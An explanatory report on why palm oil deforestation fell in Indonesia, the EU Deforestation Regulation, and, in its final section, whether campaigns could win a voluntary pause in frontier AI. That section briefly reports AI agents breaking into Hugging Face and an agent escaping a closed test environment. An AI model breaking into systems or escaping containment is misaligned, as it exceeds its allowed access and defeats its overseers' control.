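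Traders could reduce the conflict by treating industrial plantations and smallholders differently. Industrial plantations cause about three-quarters of Indonesia's oil palm deforestation, and their owners know the rules and usually have other plantations whose sales they could lose. Suspending them makes much more sense than suspending a family with a few hectares, which first needs someone to map its land and explain the rule. GAR says its training program reached 11,250 independent smallholders in 2025, a small number in a country where smallholders farm about 6 million hectares of oil palm.

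## Why palm oil deforestation fell in Indonesia

In 2012, companies in Indonesia cleared 229,000 hectares of old-growth forest for oil palm. In 2025 they cleared about 31,000 hectares, 86% less. Between those years, nearly all the big traders adopted "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies. But palm oil also became much cheaper for several years, which explains a good part of the fall. The government also restricted new permits, and many companies had already cleared most of the forest on their land. No study has convincingly shown that the pledges caused the fall, though they may have helped keep clearing low after prices recovered.

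### Forest cleared each year

Gaveau and colleagues mapped oil palm for every year from 2001 to 2019. They searched satellite images for the straight edges and gridded harvest trails of company plantations, and dated smallholdings by the year the trees disappeared. They counted forest as cleared for oil palm only if the palms or the plantation layout replaced it in the same calendar year.

TheTreeMap, Gaveau's mapping company, has continued the record for company plantations on its Nusantara Atlas website. The table's later figures come from the site's *Palm oil deforestation in Indonesia levels off in 2022*, *2023 Marks a Surge in Palm Oil Expansion in Indonesia* and *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*.

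| Year | Company plantations (hectares of forest) | Companies and smallholders (hectares of forest) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 280,000 |
| 2012 | 229,000 | 310,000 |
| 2019 | – | 59,000 |
| 2021 | 16,530 | – |
| 2022 | 22,000 | – |
| 2023 | 34,000 | – |
| 2024 | 30,956 | – |
| 2025 | 31,073 | – |

Most of the fall came early. The combined total was below 150,000 hectares in 2015 and below 100,000 from 2016 on, according to figures from the Indonesian research group Auriga Nusantara in Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil*. The fall has lasted, although companies cleared nearly twice as much in 2025, the latest year with data, as in 2021.

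The recent figures leave out smallholders, who cause about a quarter of the clearing, and young regrowth, some of which NDPE policies protect. On one concession in West Kalimantan, Auriga counted 1,534 hectares of forest loss in 2024, while Nusantara Atlas counted only 181 because it classed most of the cleared land as old agroforest and regrowth (*Industrial Palm Oil Deforestation in Indonesia Slows Slightly in 2024*).

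Trase's *Indonesia* dataset uses the same maps, so its similar figures aren't independent confirmation. But a separate study by Kemen Austin and others checked a sample of cleared points and found nearly the same total for company plantations between 2001 and 2016 (2.08 million hectares, against Gaveau's 1.97 million) and the same decline after 2012.

### Planting followed the price

The average price of crude palm oil rose from $261 a tonne in 2000 to $1,077 in 2011, as the Chinese and Indian economies grew. It then fell to $523 by 2019. The price peaked in 2008 and 2011, and new planting peaked a year later each time.

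Gaveau and colleagues found that when the price of palm oil was 1% lower, companies planted 1.08% less new land and Indonesia lost 0.68% less forest from all causes. At that rate, the price drop between 2011 and 2019 would have reduced company planting by about 54% and total forest loss by about 39%. Planting by companies and smallholders together fell by 80%, from 800,000 hectares in 2012 to 160,000 in 2019, so other causes probably contributed.

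The price effect could also be smaller than this. The estimate uses only 19 years of data. The pledges and permit freezes also began while the price was falling, so a simple correlation with price may partly reflect their effect.

The kind of land growers planted also suggests that low prices drove the decline. Forest made up 39% of the newly planted area in 2012 and 37% in 2019. If pledges had mainly pushed growers from forest onto open land, that share should have dropped, as it did for soy in the Amazon. Instead, growers planted much less on both forest and open land. The share may have stayed level because growers were also running out of open land, but a steep drop in planting on all kinds of land looks more like the result of low prices than of a rule about forests.

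### Permit freezes, peat rules and rain

In 2011 the government stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and on peatland. Companies and smallholders cleared more forest for palm oil in 2012 than in any other year on record. The freeze left existing concessions alone, so it could only reduce clearing gradually, as companies used up the land they already had, and the 2012 record doesn't prove that it failed. It also excluded previously logged forest. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) cites research that questions whether the freeze significantly reduced forest and peat loss compared with other areas.

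The freeze on new oil palm permits, from 2018 to 2021, came too late to cause the fall. It may have helped keep clearing low, and clearing rose after it ended. But the palm oil price had doubled by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the end of the freeze or the higher price caused the rise.

The government also banned clearing deep peat nationwide in 2016, the year after severe fires. Yearly deforestation for palm oil had already fallen by more than half, so the ban can explain only the later part of the decline. Companies still converted 7,593 hectares of peatland to oil palm in 2025, down from 11,686 the year before, though some of that peat may have been too shallow for the ban to cover.

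Wetter weather explains the fall in Indonesia's total forest loss better than it explains the fall in clearing for palm oil. Total loss peaked at 900,000 hectares in 2016, partly because the satellite data recorded many of the 2015 fires a year late, and then fell sharply in 2017 and 2018, which were wet. Forest that burns and turns to grassland counts toward total loss, but not as clearing for palm oil. Clearing for palm oil also stayed low in 2019, a dry year.

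Fires could cause total forest loss to jump in 2026 even if companies plant no more oil palm than before. Nusantara Atlas estimates that 2.9 million hectares burned between January and October, which puts the year on course to be the worst in its record.

### Was there any forest left to clear?

On the concessions Stigler and colleagues studied, companies cleared about half of the forest between 2001 and 2012. By then, forest covered only about a tenth of the average concession. Many companies therefore had little forest left to clear, regardless of their pledges.

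However, Indonesia as a whole still had forest to clear. Trase reported in 2024 that the country's oil palm concessions contained 2.4 million hectares of intact forest, enough for about ten years of clearing at the 2012 rate. Much of it is probably in remote concessions with no mill nearby, where starting a plantation costs more. Clearing had become less profitable, which would have made low prices a stronger deterrent.

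### What certification achieved

Researchers could study certification before they could study company pledges, because the RSPO publishes which plantations it has certified. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson et al., 2018) used satellite records of tree loss to estimate how much forest certified plantations would have cleared without certification. It found that certification significantly reduced deforestation but did not significantly reduce fire or the clearing of peatland.

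The total benefit of certification was small because companies mostly certified older plantations with little forest. Kimberly Carlson told UC Santa Barbara's news service that certification was benefiting less than 1% of the forest left in Indonesia's oil palm plantations.

Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, studied whether certification also affected nearby land in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Certification reduced illegal clearing and brought land use closer to the government's zoning. But some clearing moved out of the state forest zone, where oil palm is prohibited, and onto land outside it. The researchers could not distinguish the total reduction in deforestation, including direct and indirect effects, from zero, and their estimate was tiny compared with all the deforestation in Kalimantan's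 oil palm concessions.

These results are weak evidence about NDPE policies, which are meant to cover every supplier. RSPO certifies only about a fifth of the world's palm oil, and its strict no-deforestation rules date from late 2018.

### The best test of the pledges

The evidence that company pledges reduced deforestation is mixed. In 2022, SEI reported that exporters with zero-deforestation commitments had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors. Robert Heilmayr, who led the research, called this the first clear evidence of a link. The difference disappeared in Trase's next data, where exporters with commitments had 0.27 hectares of deforestation per 1,000 tonnes and those without had 0.23. Both figures were far below the industry's 2012 average of 8.7.

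Heilmayr, Stigler and colleagues later produced the strongest study so far. They used company reports to link plantations to mills, and mills to the companies that owned them or bought their oil. They then compared how much deforestation fell on plantations with and without a link to a no-deforestation commitment. In the main comparison, a plantation counted as linked if the mill's owner had made a commitment.

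| Commitment by the mill's owner | Concessions | Yearly deforestation, 2001–2012 | Yearly deforestation, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| No | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% |

Companies with commitments largely kept them. From 2018 to 2020, concessions linked to a commitment lost about 7,000 hectares of forest to oil palm in total. But deforestation fell almost as much on other concessions, and the difference of 0.12 percentage points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the commitments had no additional effect. Chandra and colleagues similarly found that deforestation was low in smallholder villages near committed companies, but about as low in other smallholder villages.

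"No detectable effect" would be a safer conclusion. The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the study would probably have missed an effect of 0.66 points, the size Heilmayr and colleagues found for the Soy Moratorium. By 2018 so little forest was being cleared in uncommitted concessions that commitments could have prevented hardly any clearing. The study is good evidence that mill owners' own commitments did not cause most of the fall, but weak evidence about whether commitments would hold back clearing if pressure to clear forest returned.

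The comparison group is also a problem, because most of the "uncommitted" concessions in the table were probably selling to refiners with NDPE policies. When the researchers looked at the refiners buying the oil instead of the mills' owners, 86% of the concessions they could link had a committed buyer. They also tried a stricter group with no commitment on either measure. Their checks largely confirmed the result, but that group can't have included more than 27 concessions.

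### Why soy was easier to measure

The effect of the palm oil commitments is harder to measure than that of the Soy Moratorium, which had a clear start date and boundaries, so researchers could compare land it covered with land it didn't. Palm oil companies made their commitments one by one, mostly in 2013 and 2014, and some did not start carrying them out until 2018. The commitments usually applied to all of a company's operations in every country, and by 2020 they covered most of the refining industry. Palm oil prices were also falling for most of that time.

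Mills also change customers often. The average mill sold to 2.2 refining companies a year, and a refiner that bought from a mill one year had only a 47% chance of buying from it the next. A grower whose mill sells to refiners without no-deforestation commitments might therefore avoid clearing forest, because next year's customer could refuse the fruit. The commitments would then reduce clearing among growers supplying both committed and uncommitted refiners, and comparing the two groups would show no effect.

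Stigler and colleagues instead used concessions with no known buyer as the comparison group. They found a large effect in some versions of this test, but only where the two groups were already following different trends before any company made a commitment. They found little effect in the more believable versions.

### When the price recovered

Palm oil prices alone probably do not account for the fall. The price averaged $1,039 a tonne in 2021, almost as high as in 2011, yet companies cleared only about 22,000 hectares of forest in 2022, compared with 229,000 in 2012. Even in 2023, when company planting rose by 59%, they cleared less than a sixth as much forest as in 2012. Inflation had made the 2021 price worth somewhat less, and companies need time to restart planting after a long pause, but neither seems enough to explain the difference.

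Something besides low prices must therefore have been limiting clearing by then. A shortage of convenient forest explains part of the decline, but it is a poor explanation for Papua, where forest covered 83% of the land in 2019. Nusantara Atlas found that palm oil companies cleared 7,333 hectares there in 2025, twice as much as in 2024 but less than a quarter of what they cleared in 2015. The remaining explanations are the permit freezes, the pledges and the high cost of building in remote places, and no one has managed to separate their effects.

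The list of companies still clearing forest is some evidence that the pledges worked. Nusantara Atlas attributes 30% of the 2025 total to companies it links to the Fangiono family, and another 9% to First Borneo, which many traders refuse to buy from. Concessions owned by Golden Agri-Resources, IOI and Goodhope are also on the list, but with only 51 to 59 hectares each. This pattern would be expected if the pledges restrained most large companies but not those with other buyers or hidden owners. The list would look much the same, though, if the large companies simply had less forest left to clear.

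### Biodiesel and state-backed farms

While clearing for palm oil stayed level, deforestation for other purposes rose sharply. Auriga Nusantara estimated that Indonesia lost 433,751 hectares of forest in 2025, up from 261,575 in 2024 (The Star, *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025*, 2026). More than 78,000 hectares of the 2025 loss were connected to government programs for self-sufficiency in food and energy (Soeriaatmadja, *Next steps unclear after Indonesia's pledge to stop clearing forests*, 2026). Auriga also found that 71% of the 2025 loss was inside the forest estate.

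Indonesia still had forest to clear, and the government was willing to let some projects clear it. This makes scarce land and strict officials less likely explanations for why palm oil companies held back, which is modest evidence that the pledges helped. The evidence is only modest because a state-backed rice or sugar project can get land and money that an ordinary plantation company can't.

Biodiesel could test the pledges more directly, because it creates demand from buyers who don't ask about forests. Indonesia used more than half of its own palm oil in 2024, a record due partly to biodiesel, according to Eco-Business' *Domestic demand eclipses exports in Indonesia's palm oil deforestation*. So far this demand hasn't increased total clearing by companies, which has been slightly lower since 2023.

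That could change if the government makes new land available. It is considering turning millions of hectares of "degraded forests" into plantations to supply a higher biodiesel blend, as Hanung (2026) reports in *Biodiesel push risks reviving palm oil deforestation*. Depending on how officials define "degraded", this could include logged forest that NDPE policies protect. A 2.3-million-hectare development plan in South Papua already includes oil palm, rice and sugarcane. Companies had cleared only about 40,000 hectares of that area when Nusantara Atlas described the plan in 2026.

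The government has since promised to stop clearing forest for food and biofuel crops and to use degraded land instead. *Papua forest clearing tests Indonesia's deforestation pledge* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that satellite images later showed 2,633 hectares of new clearing on a sugarcane concession in South Papua. Officials have not made clear whether the promise covers existing concessions. If it doesn't, companies will still be able to clear forest on them, as they could under the 2011 freeze.

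## From company pledges to the EU Deforestation Regulation

Company pledges bind only the companies that make them, while the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) will bind every company that sells certain goods in the European Union. It is due to apply from 30 December 2026, after two one-year postponements. But it covers only goods that companies sell in the EU or export from it, so a trader could send compliant soy to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

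### The missed promises for 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of manufacturers and retailers that includes Nestlé and Unilever, promised to change how its members bought soy, palm oil, beef and paper in order to help bring net deforestation to zero by 2020. Four years later, governments, companies and campaign groups signed the New York Declaration on Forests. Their goals for 2020 were to halve the loss of natural forest and to help companies remove deforestation from their farm supply chains.

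They missed these targets. The Brazilian Amazon lost about twice as much forest in 2020 as in 2014, though clearing for palm oil in Indonesia had fallen sharply.

Villoria and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, apart from the Soy Moratorium, companies had not yet carried out most of their zero-deforestation policies for Brazilian soy. Louis Dreyfus and COFCO had made their wider soy pledges only in 2018 and 2019, too late to change much by the deadline.

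A company that tried to keep its pledge had to compete with others that had promised nothing. A law removes that disadvantage within Europe, which helps explain why some brands came to support one. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that urged the EU in 2025 not to delay the regulation again.

Checking was also weak, and still is. Ojeda (2026), in *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation*, reports that the four companies traded with a farmer after Brazil's environmental agency had found 1,800 hectares of unauthorized clearing on one of the farmer's properties in Piauí, outside the Amazon. The beans may have come from a different property, but a European customer would have had little way of knowing whether they did.

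### What the law requires

The European Commission proposed the law on 17 November 2021, less than a year after the 2020 deadline, and the EU adopted it in May 2023, according to European Sources Online.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023) covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, plus a list of products made from them. The goods must come from land that has not been deforested since 31 December 2020, and their production must have followed the laws of the country of origin. The company must file a "due diligence statement" declaring that it has checked both points and found no more than a negligible risk of non-compliance.

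The regulation defines deforestation as turning forest into farmland, even where that is legal. A forest is an area of more than half a hectare where trees over five meters tall cover more than 10% of the ground, or could grow to do so. This low threshold includes some of the denser parts of the Cerrado. The definition excludes the Cerrado's open grassland, as well as treeless peat, which NDPE policies protect.

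The regulation's product list covers soybeans, soy meal and soy oil, but not chicken or pork. Had the rules applied in 2005, Cargill would have had to trace the soy it shipped to Europe for McDonald's chickens, but it could have raised the chickens in Brazil on the same soy and shipped the meat to Europe without tracing anything.

The Commission classes countries as low, standard or high risk, mainly by how fast they are losing forest and expanding farmland. In May 2025 it classed the United States and all EU members as low risk, Brazil and Indonesia as standard risk, and only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high risk. Companies buying from low-risk countries can usually skip the formal risk assessment, but they still have to collect information on where the goods came from.

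Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of companies dealing in goods from low-risk countries, 3% for standard risk and 9% for high risk. At the 3% rate, random selection would mean a check about once in 33 years for an importer of Brazilian soy, but authorities must choose by risk, so a large soy importer should face more checks. Anyone can also send an authority evidence of a breach, and the authority must assess it. Campaign groups that already investigate traders could therefore prompt official inspections.

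National governments set the penalties, but the maximum fine for a company must be at least 4% of its yearly turnover in the EU. Authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, and can temporarily ban serious or repeat offenders from trading in these products.

### One shipload of soy

This example uses invented numbers. A ship carries 60,000 tonnes of soybeans from Santarém to Rotterdam. At a yield of 3.5 tonnes per hectare, the beans grew on about 17,000 hectares, spread across 40 farms.

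The importer first collects the boundaries of every plot that supplied the cargo, along with harvest dates, suppliers' names and evidence that the soy was legal. For a plot of four hectares or less, a single pair of coordinates is enough. The importer can compare the boundaries with satellite images to look for clearing since the end of 2020. It must also consider other risks, such as forged documents or beans of unknown origin. If the risk is more than negligible, the importer has to get better evidence, for instance by commissioning an audit, before importing the beans. It then files its statement in the EU's online system, takes legal responsibility for the cargo and gives customs the reference number.

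Now suppose one farm supplied 70 tonnes from 20 hectares of forest cleared in 2022. That is about 0.1% of the cargo, but the beans went through the same silos as the rest and can't be picked out, so the importer can't lawfully sell any of the 60,000 tonnes in the EU. The trader has to refuse such beans or keep them separate from the start.

This is a much stricter test than the traceability figures palm oil traders publish. Wilmar can trace 90% of its oil to plantations, but if it mixed in the other 10%, it could not sell any of the mixture in Europe.

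If inspectors suspect a problem, they can hold the cargo for three working days and extend the hold while they investigate. Companies that buy the soy after it enters Europe have less paperwork. A crusher that buys the beans must keep the reference number of the importer's statement, and a feed company that buys the meal only has to record who supplied it and who bought its feed.

### How the law differs from the soy pact

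| | Soy Moratorium | EUDR |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | July 2008 | 31 December 2020 |
| Area | Amazon biome | Forest anywhere in the world |
| What one forbidden clearing blocks | Soy from the whole property | Goods from that plot |
| Who pays for checking | The traders, jointly | Each importer, plus governments for inspections |
| Who verifies | A shared satellite survey and outside auditors | National authorities |
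| Soy sold to China | Covered, if a signatory bought it | Not covered |

In the earlier example, the pact blocked a whole 440-hectare soy farm because the owner had cleared 40 hectares of it in 2012. Under the EUDR, that clearing is early enough to pass the deforestation test, although the soy could still fail the legality test if the owner had no permit. If the owner had cleared the 40 hectares in 2022, the EUDR would bar soy from that plot, but the owner could apparently still sell the crop from the other 400 hectares to Europe. This makes the EUDR a weaker deterrent than the pact in such cases. But the EUDR also covers small clearings that the pact ignored and forest outside the Amazon.

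The law also avoids some of the problems that ended the pact. Each company follows a public rule separately, so rivals don't have to make an agreement that CADE could call a cartel. Mato Grosso's tax law makes an exception for standards required by law in the destination country, but only for that shipment. A trader that joined with others to apply the European standard to soy bound for China might lose its tax benefits, so traders have a reason to keep the two supplies separate.

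### Will traders clean up their whole supply?

Villoria and colleagues also used their trade model to estimate what a European import rule would have achieved between 2011 and 2016. They assumed that all 155 traders selling Brazilian soy to the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land for any of their customers, including those in China. In the model, the rule again took effect only where these traders handled at least 75% of a municipality's soy exports.

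| Simulated rule, 2011–2016 | Share of Brazil's soy area covered | Share of Brazil's forest covered | Forest saved worldwide, after leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium alone | 10% | 10% | 180,000 hectares |
| All soy pledges carried out | 27% | 13% | 288,000 hectares |
| All traders selling to the EU | 52% | 15% | 398,000 hectares |

The European rule would have saved more than twice as much forest as the pact, and considerably more than all the companies' promises combined. A Chinese rule would have saved 408,000 hectares, about as much as the European one, because most of the traders sell to both markets.

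These savings depend on the traders applying the rule to everything they buy. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that separate supply chains are costly to run, as the industry found when it tried to keep genetically modified and conventional soy apart. But the industry had some success in separating them. In 2006, Santarém was handling only conventional soy. The researchers also warn that traders might divide their supply or leave the European market.

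Dividing it would also be easy in one respect, because most soy already complies. By 2022–23, nearly 97% of the Amazon's soy area was on land that met the pact's 2008 cutoff, and the EU's 2020 cutoff is more lenient. The EU took 9% of Brazil's soy exports in 2017. If all those exports had complied at the Amazon's rate, traders would have had more than ten times the compliant soy the EU needed, without turning away a single farm. The main obstacle is keeping the beans separate. Experts in Correio do Povo's *Rastreabilidade ambiental da soja avança, mas ainda desafia cadeia produtiva* say Brazil still has to connect its data on where soy grows and adapt its logistics to meet the European rules.

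The simulation therefore looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. It also modeled a halt to all conversion of forest to farmland in the municipalities it covered, while the EUDR would let an owner clear forest there and sell the crop to China.

### Two postponements and a lighter law

Large companies originally had to comply from 30 December 2024. The EU postponed the date to December 2025, then postponed it again in a change that took effect on 26 December 2025, four days before the rules would have started.

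*Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) explains that companies and governments needed more time and that the online system faced much more traffic than its designers had expected. The EU also wanted to reduce the burden on business, so the amendment requires a statement only from the company that first brings the goods to market. Later buyers, especially large ones, used to share some of that work, but now they mostly keep records.

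This should cut a lot of duplicate paperwork without losing much information if the first company's check is good, but fewer companies are likely to notice a poor one. The amendment also delays the automatic link between customs offices and the online system from June 2028 to December 2029. Until then, customs officers and inspectors will have to alert each other to suspicious cargoes by other means.

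A Commission review in May 2026 kept the December start. SCS Global Services, a certification company that stands to gain business from the law, puts the reduction in compliance costs at 75% in 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*. In July the Commission also revised the product list, subject to scrutiny by Parliament and national governments. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that the revision removed leather and hides, which were among the main targets of Greenpeace's 2009 cattle campaign, and added some palm oil derivatives from December 2027.

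Under the current timetable, large companies must comply from 30 December 2026, and individuals and the smallest firms generally from 30 June 2027, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation*. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) gave the same December date, and no further delay had emerged by early December.

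### The objections

Brazil's main complaint is that the EU will refuse crops from land that Brazilian law allowed the owner to clear, which is similar to the soy growers' complaint about the pact. In September 2024 two Brazilian ministers asked the EU not to apply the law, which they called unilateral and punitive. The Commission answers that a rule based only on legality would reward governments for weakening their forest laws. That is a serious risk, but it does not settle whether Europe should decide how Brazilians use their land. Brazilian farm groups have also tried to show that they can comply. Correio do Povo's *Agro brasileiro dialoga com a União Europeia sobre Lei Antidesmatamento* describes a mission to Europe where they presented a platform with information on the status of rural properties.

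Indonesia and Malaysia argued that the law discriminated against palm oil and would shut out small growers. The Commission replied that the same rules apply to European producers, and in 2023 it set up a joint task force with the two countries.

The 2025 amendment strengthened the charge of unequal treatment. It lets small producers who sell their own goods in the EU file a single simple declaration, with a postal address instead of coordinates, but only if they are in a low-risk country. A small forest owner in Finland can qualify under this rule, unlike a family growing oil palm in Sumatra. Few such families export directly, so they would rarely have to file anything themselves. But mills may demand coordinates from them, or decide that buying from large plantations is simpler.

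Malaysian smallholder associations petitioned the EU about the law in March 2023. The Commission has said that growers can record their location with an ordinary mobile phone. The law suggests that importers help smallholders with training and investment but doesn't require it. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (October 2026) still listed fairness to smallholders among the unsolved problems, along with inaccurate data and complex supply chains.

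The United States asked for a delay in 2024, mainly because its paper industry mixes wood from many forests and could not easily trace it to individual plots. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU accepted that American production posed a negligible risk to the world's forests and promised to address exporters' concerns. The US government later took a different position on Brazil's forests, citing Mato Grosso's tax law in support of a tariff.

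### Did the pledges prepare the way for the law?

The EU could build on the companies' pledges. The soy pact had shown that buyers could use satellite maps and property boundaries to apply a cutoff date to thousands of farms, and palm oil traders had spent years collecting suppliers' locations. Companies that had already paid for such systems also had less to fear from a law, and something to gain if it imposed similar costs on their rivals.

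The pledges may also have delayed the law, since governments could wait to see whether companies kept their promises for 2020. The EU had passed a law against illegal timber in 2010, so it was willing to regulate forest products well before it regulated soy and palm oil. But timber was politically easier, because that law only banned wood cut in violation of the source country's own laws. Nobody can say whether the EU would have acted on soy sooner without the pledges.

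Greenpeace's soy campaign won a rule from the traders in less than four months, while the EUDR will have taken just over five years from proposal to application. If the regulation had applied from 30 December 2025, it would have covered soy bound for Europe two days before Mato Grosso's tax provision took effect. Its second postponement left Amazon soy without either the moratorium or the regulation for almost all of 2026.

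## Could a campaign win a voluntary pause in frontier AI?

In a voluntary pause, rival AI companies would agree not to train or release models beyond a stated limit. No law would require this, so customers, employees and the public would have to pressure the companies to agree. The Soy Moratorium is the obvious precedent, since competing traders jointly accepted one rule.

A company can also pause work on its own, and two did in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In November Anthropic delayed its next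 pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Their competitors did not have to do anything in return. OpenAI complained of "a real competitive cost", and Cargill might have made the same complaint if it had been the only trader to refuse soy from newly cleared land.

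In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early design for a joint pause, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to hold developers to this: public pressure, a contract among them, a shared auditor, or a law. A pause under any of the first three would be voluntary in the sense used here.

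### Who is AI's McDonald's?

McDonald's could give in easily because it didn't grow soy or clear forest. The companies that own the best-known AI brands, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also train the models. A campaign against ChatGPT therefore asks OpenAI to restrict its own main product, which is more like pressuring Cargill than McDonald's.

Large corporate customers are a better match. Apple, for example, agreed in January 2026 to base new versions of Siri on Google's Gemini models. Apple or a bank could promise to buy only from developers that stay below a limit, while still using the models it already has. If enough customers did this, a developer would have fewer buyers for a model beyond the limit.

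But McDonald's didn't need soy from newly cleared land, because soy from older fields was just as good. A bank does want the better model, especially if its competitors might get it. Greenpeace could also connect a chicken nugget to a cleared field, while the worst harms that AI campaigners fear haven't happened yet. The Hugging Face break-in is probably their best evidence, and it involved OpenAI's own tests rather than a product a customer had bought.

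Campaigners could also target investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Campaigners could accuse the company of hypocrisy, a charge McDonald's was also open to over its beef promise. But investors who pay such prices expect growth, so they have more reason to oppose a pause than to demand one.

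Employees may have the most influence. More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that other companies then became "much more interested" in those practices. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible because a lab can replace a lost subscriber much more easily than a leading researcher.

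### What campaigns have achieved

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but no major lab stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, founded the AI company xAI that year.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has been more persistent. In 2025 it staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released a model before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians then signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. The protest and the letter drew attention to the late report, but they did not get Google to train less.

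The Midas Project modeled itself on corporate animal welfare campaigns, so its approach is close to Greenpeace's. It tracks whether labs keep their published safety promises, and in 2025 it campaigned over OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI kept its nonprofit formally in control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the plan and probably influenced the outcome far more than campaigners did.

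The boycott with the clearest result was QuitGPT, which did not seek a pause. In early 2026 it urged people to cancel ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. Many users switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. Within days OpenAI amended the contract to add limits on domestic surveillance. So AI companies do respond when customers leave, at least when the demand is narrow and they can meet it by changing a few clauses. But the boycott also sent money to another company developing frontier AI. A boycott meant to slow AI would need to hit all the leading labs, or reward one for accepting a limit.

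The slowdowns later in 2026 had more immediate causes. OpenAI acted after its agents got out of control, and Amodei gave security and alignment as Anthropic's main reasons. Years of campaigning may have made these decisions easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it caused them.

### "If the others do"

Several leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

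These statements are easy to make because they rarely name the companies that would have to join, the limit or the date, so nobody can hold the speaker to them. In March 2026 protesters marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if the others did. The demand was sensible, because matching promises that named the companies and the limit would be close to an agreement. Wilmar's chairman also waited months for his rivals before a conditional contract from Unilever gave him a reason to go first.

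Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens a company's promise to pause on its own. In 2023 the company committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much looser commitment to consider a delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going.

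Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. So the company slowed down, at least briefly, even though its written promise had become weaker. But a delay that managers choose is less useful to a competitor deciding whether to wait, because those managers can also end it.

### How many companies would have to join?

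Frontier AI looks at least as concentrated as the soy trade. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord is not a pause, but it shows that one host can bring most of the American companies needed for a pause into a single agreement.

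The problem is the companies missing from that table. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the leaders. OpenAI expects models from around the world to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and its developer doesn't need the approval of companies like McDonald's or Apple.

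If the leaders stop and the best outsider is six months behind, the outsider will catch up in six months at its current speed. If half of its progress came from copying the leaders' methods and outputs, it might take a year. A pause of a few months would therefore shrink the leaders' lead, and a pause of several years would eliminate it unless the outsiders join or can't get the computing power.

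Developers who don't join a pause would be easiest to stop by limiting their computing power. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's AI computing capacity. If these companies refused to supply any training run above a limit, they could restrict developers who never agreed to that limit, as the soy traders restricted farmers.

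But they have little reason to refuse. The traders could replace barred soy with soy from old fields, whereas a chip company that turns away a buyer loses a sale. Google trains frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in companies that do. China is also developing its own chips, partly because American export controls have made foreign supply unreliable.

### Where to draw the line

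The soy traders used a date and a map to set their limit, but AI companies would need a number that tracks what a model can do, that outsiders can check, and that engineers can't easily get around.

| Possible limit | Why it is attractive | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
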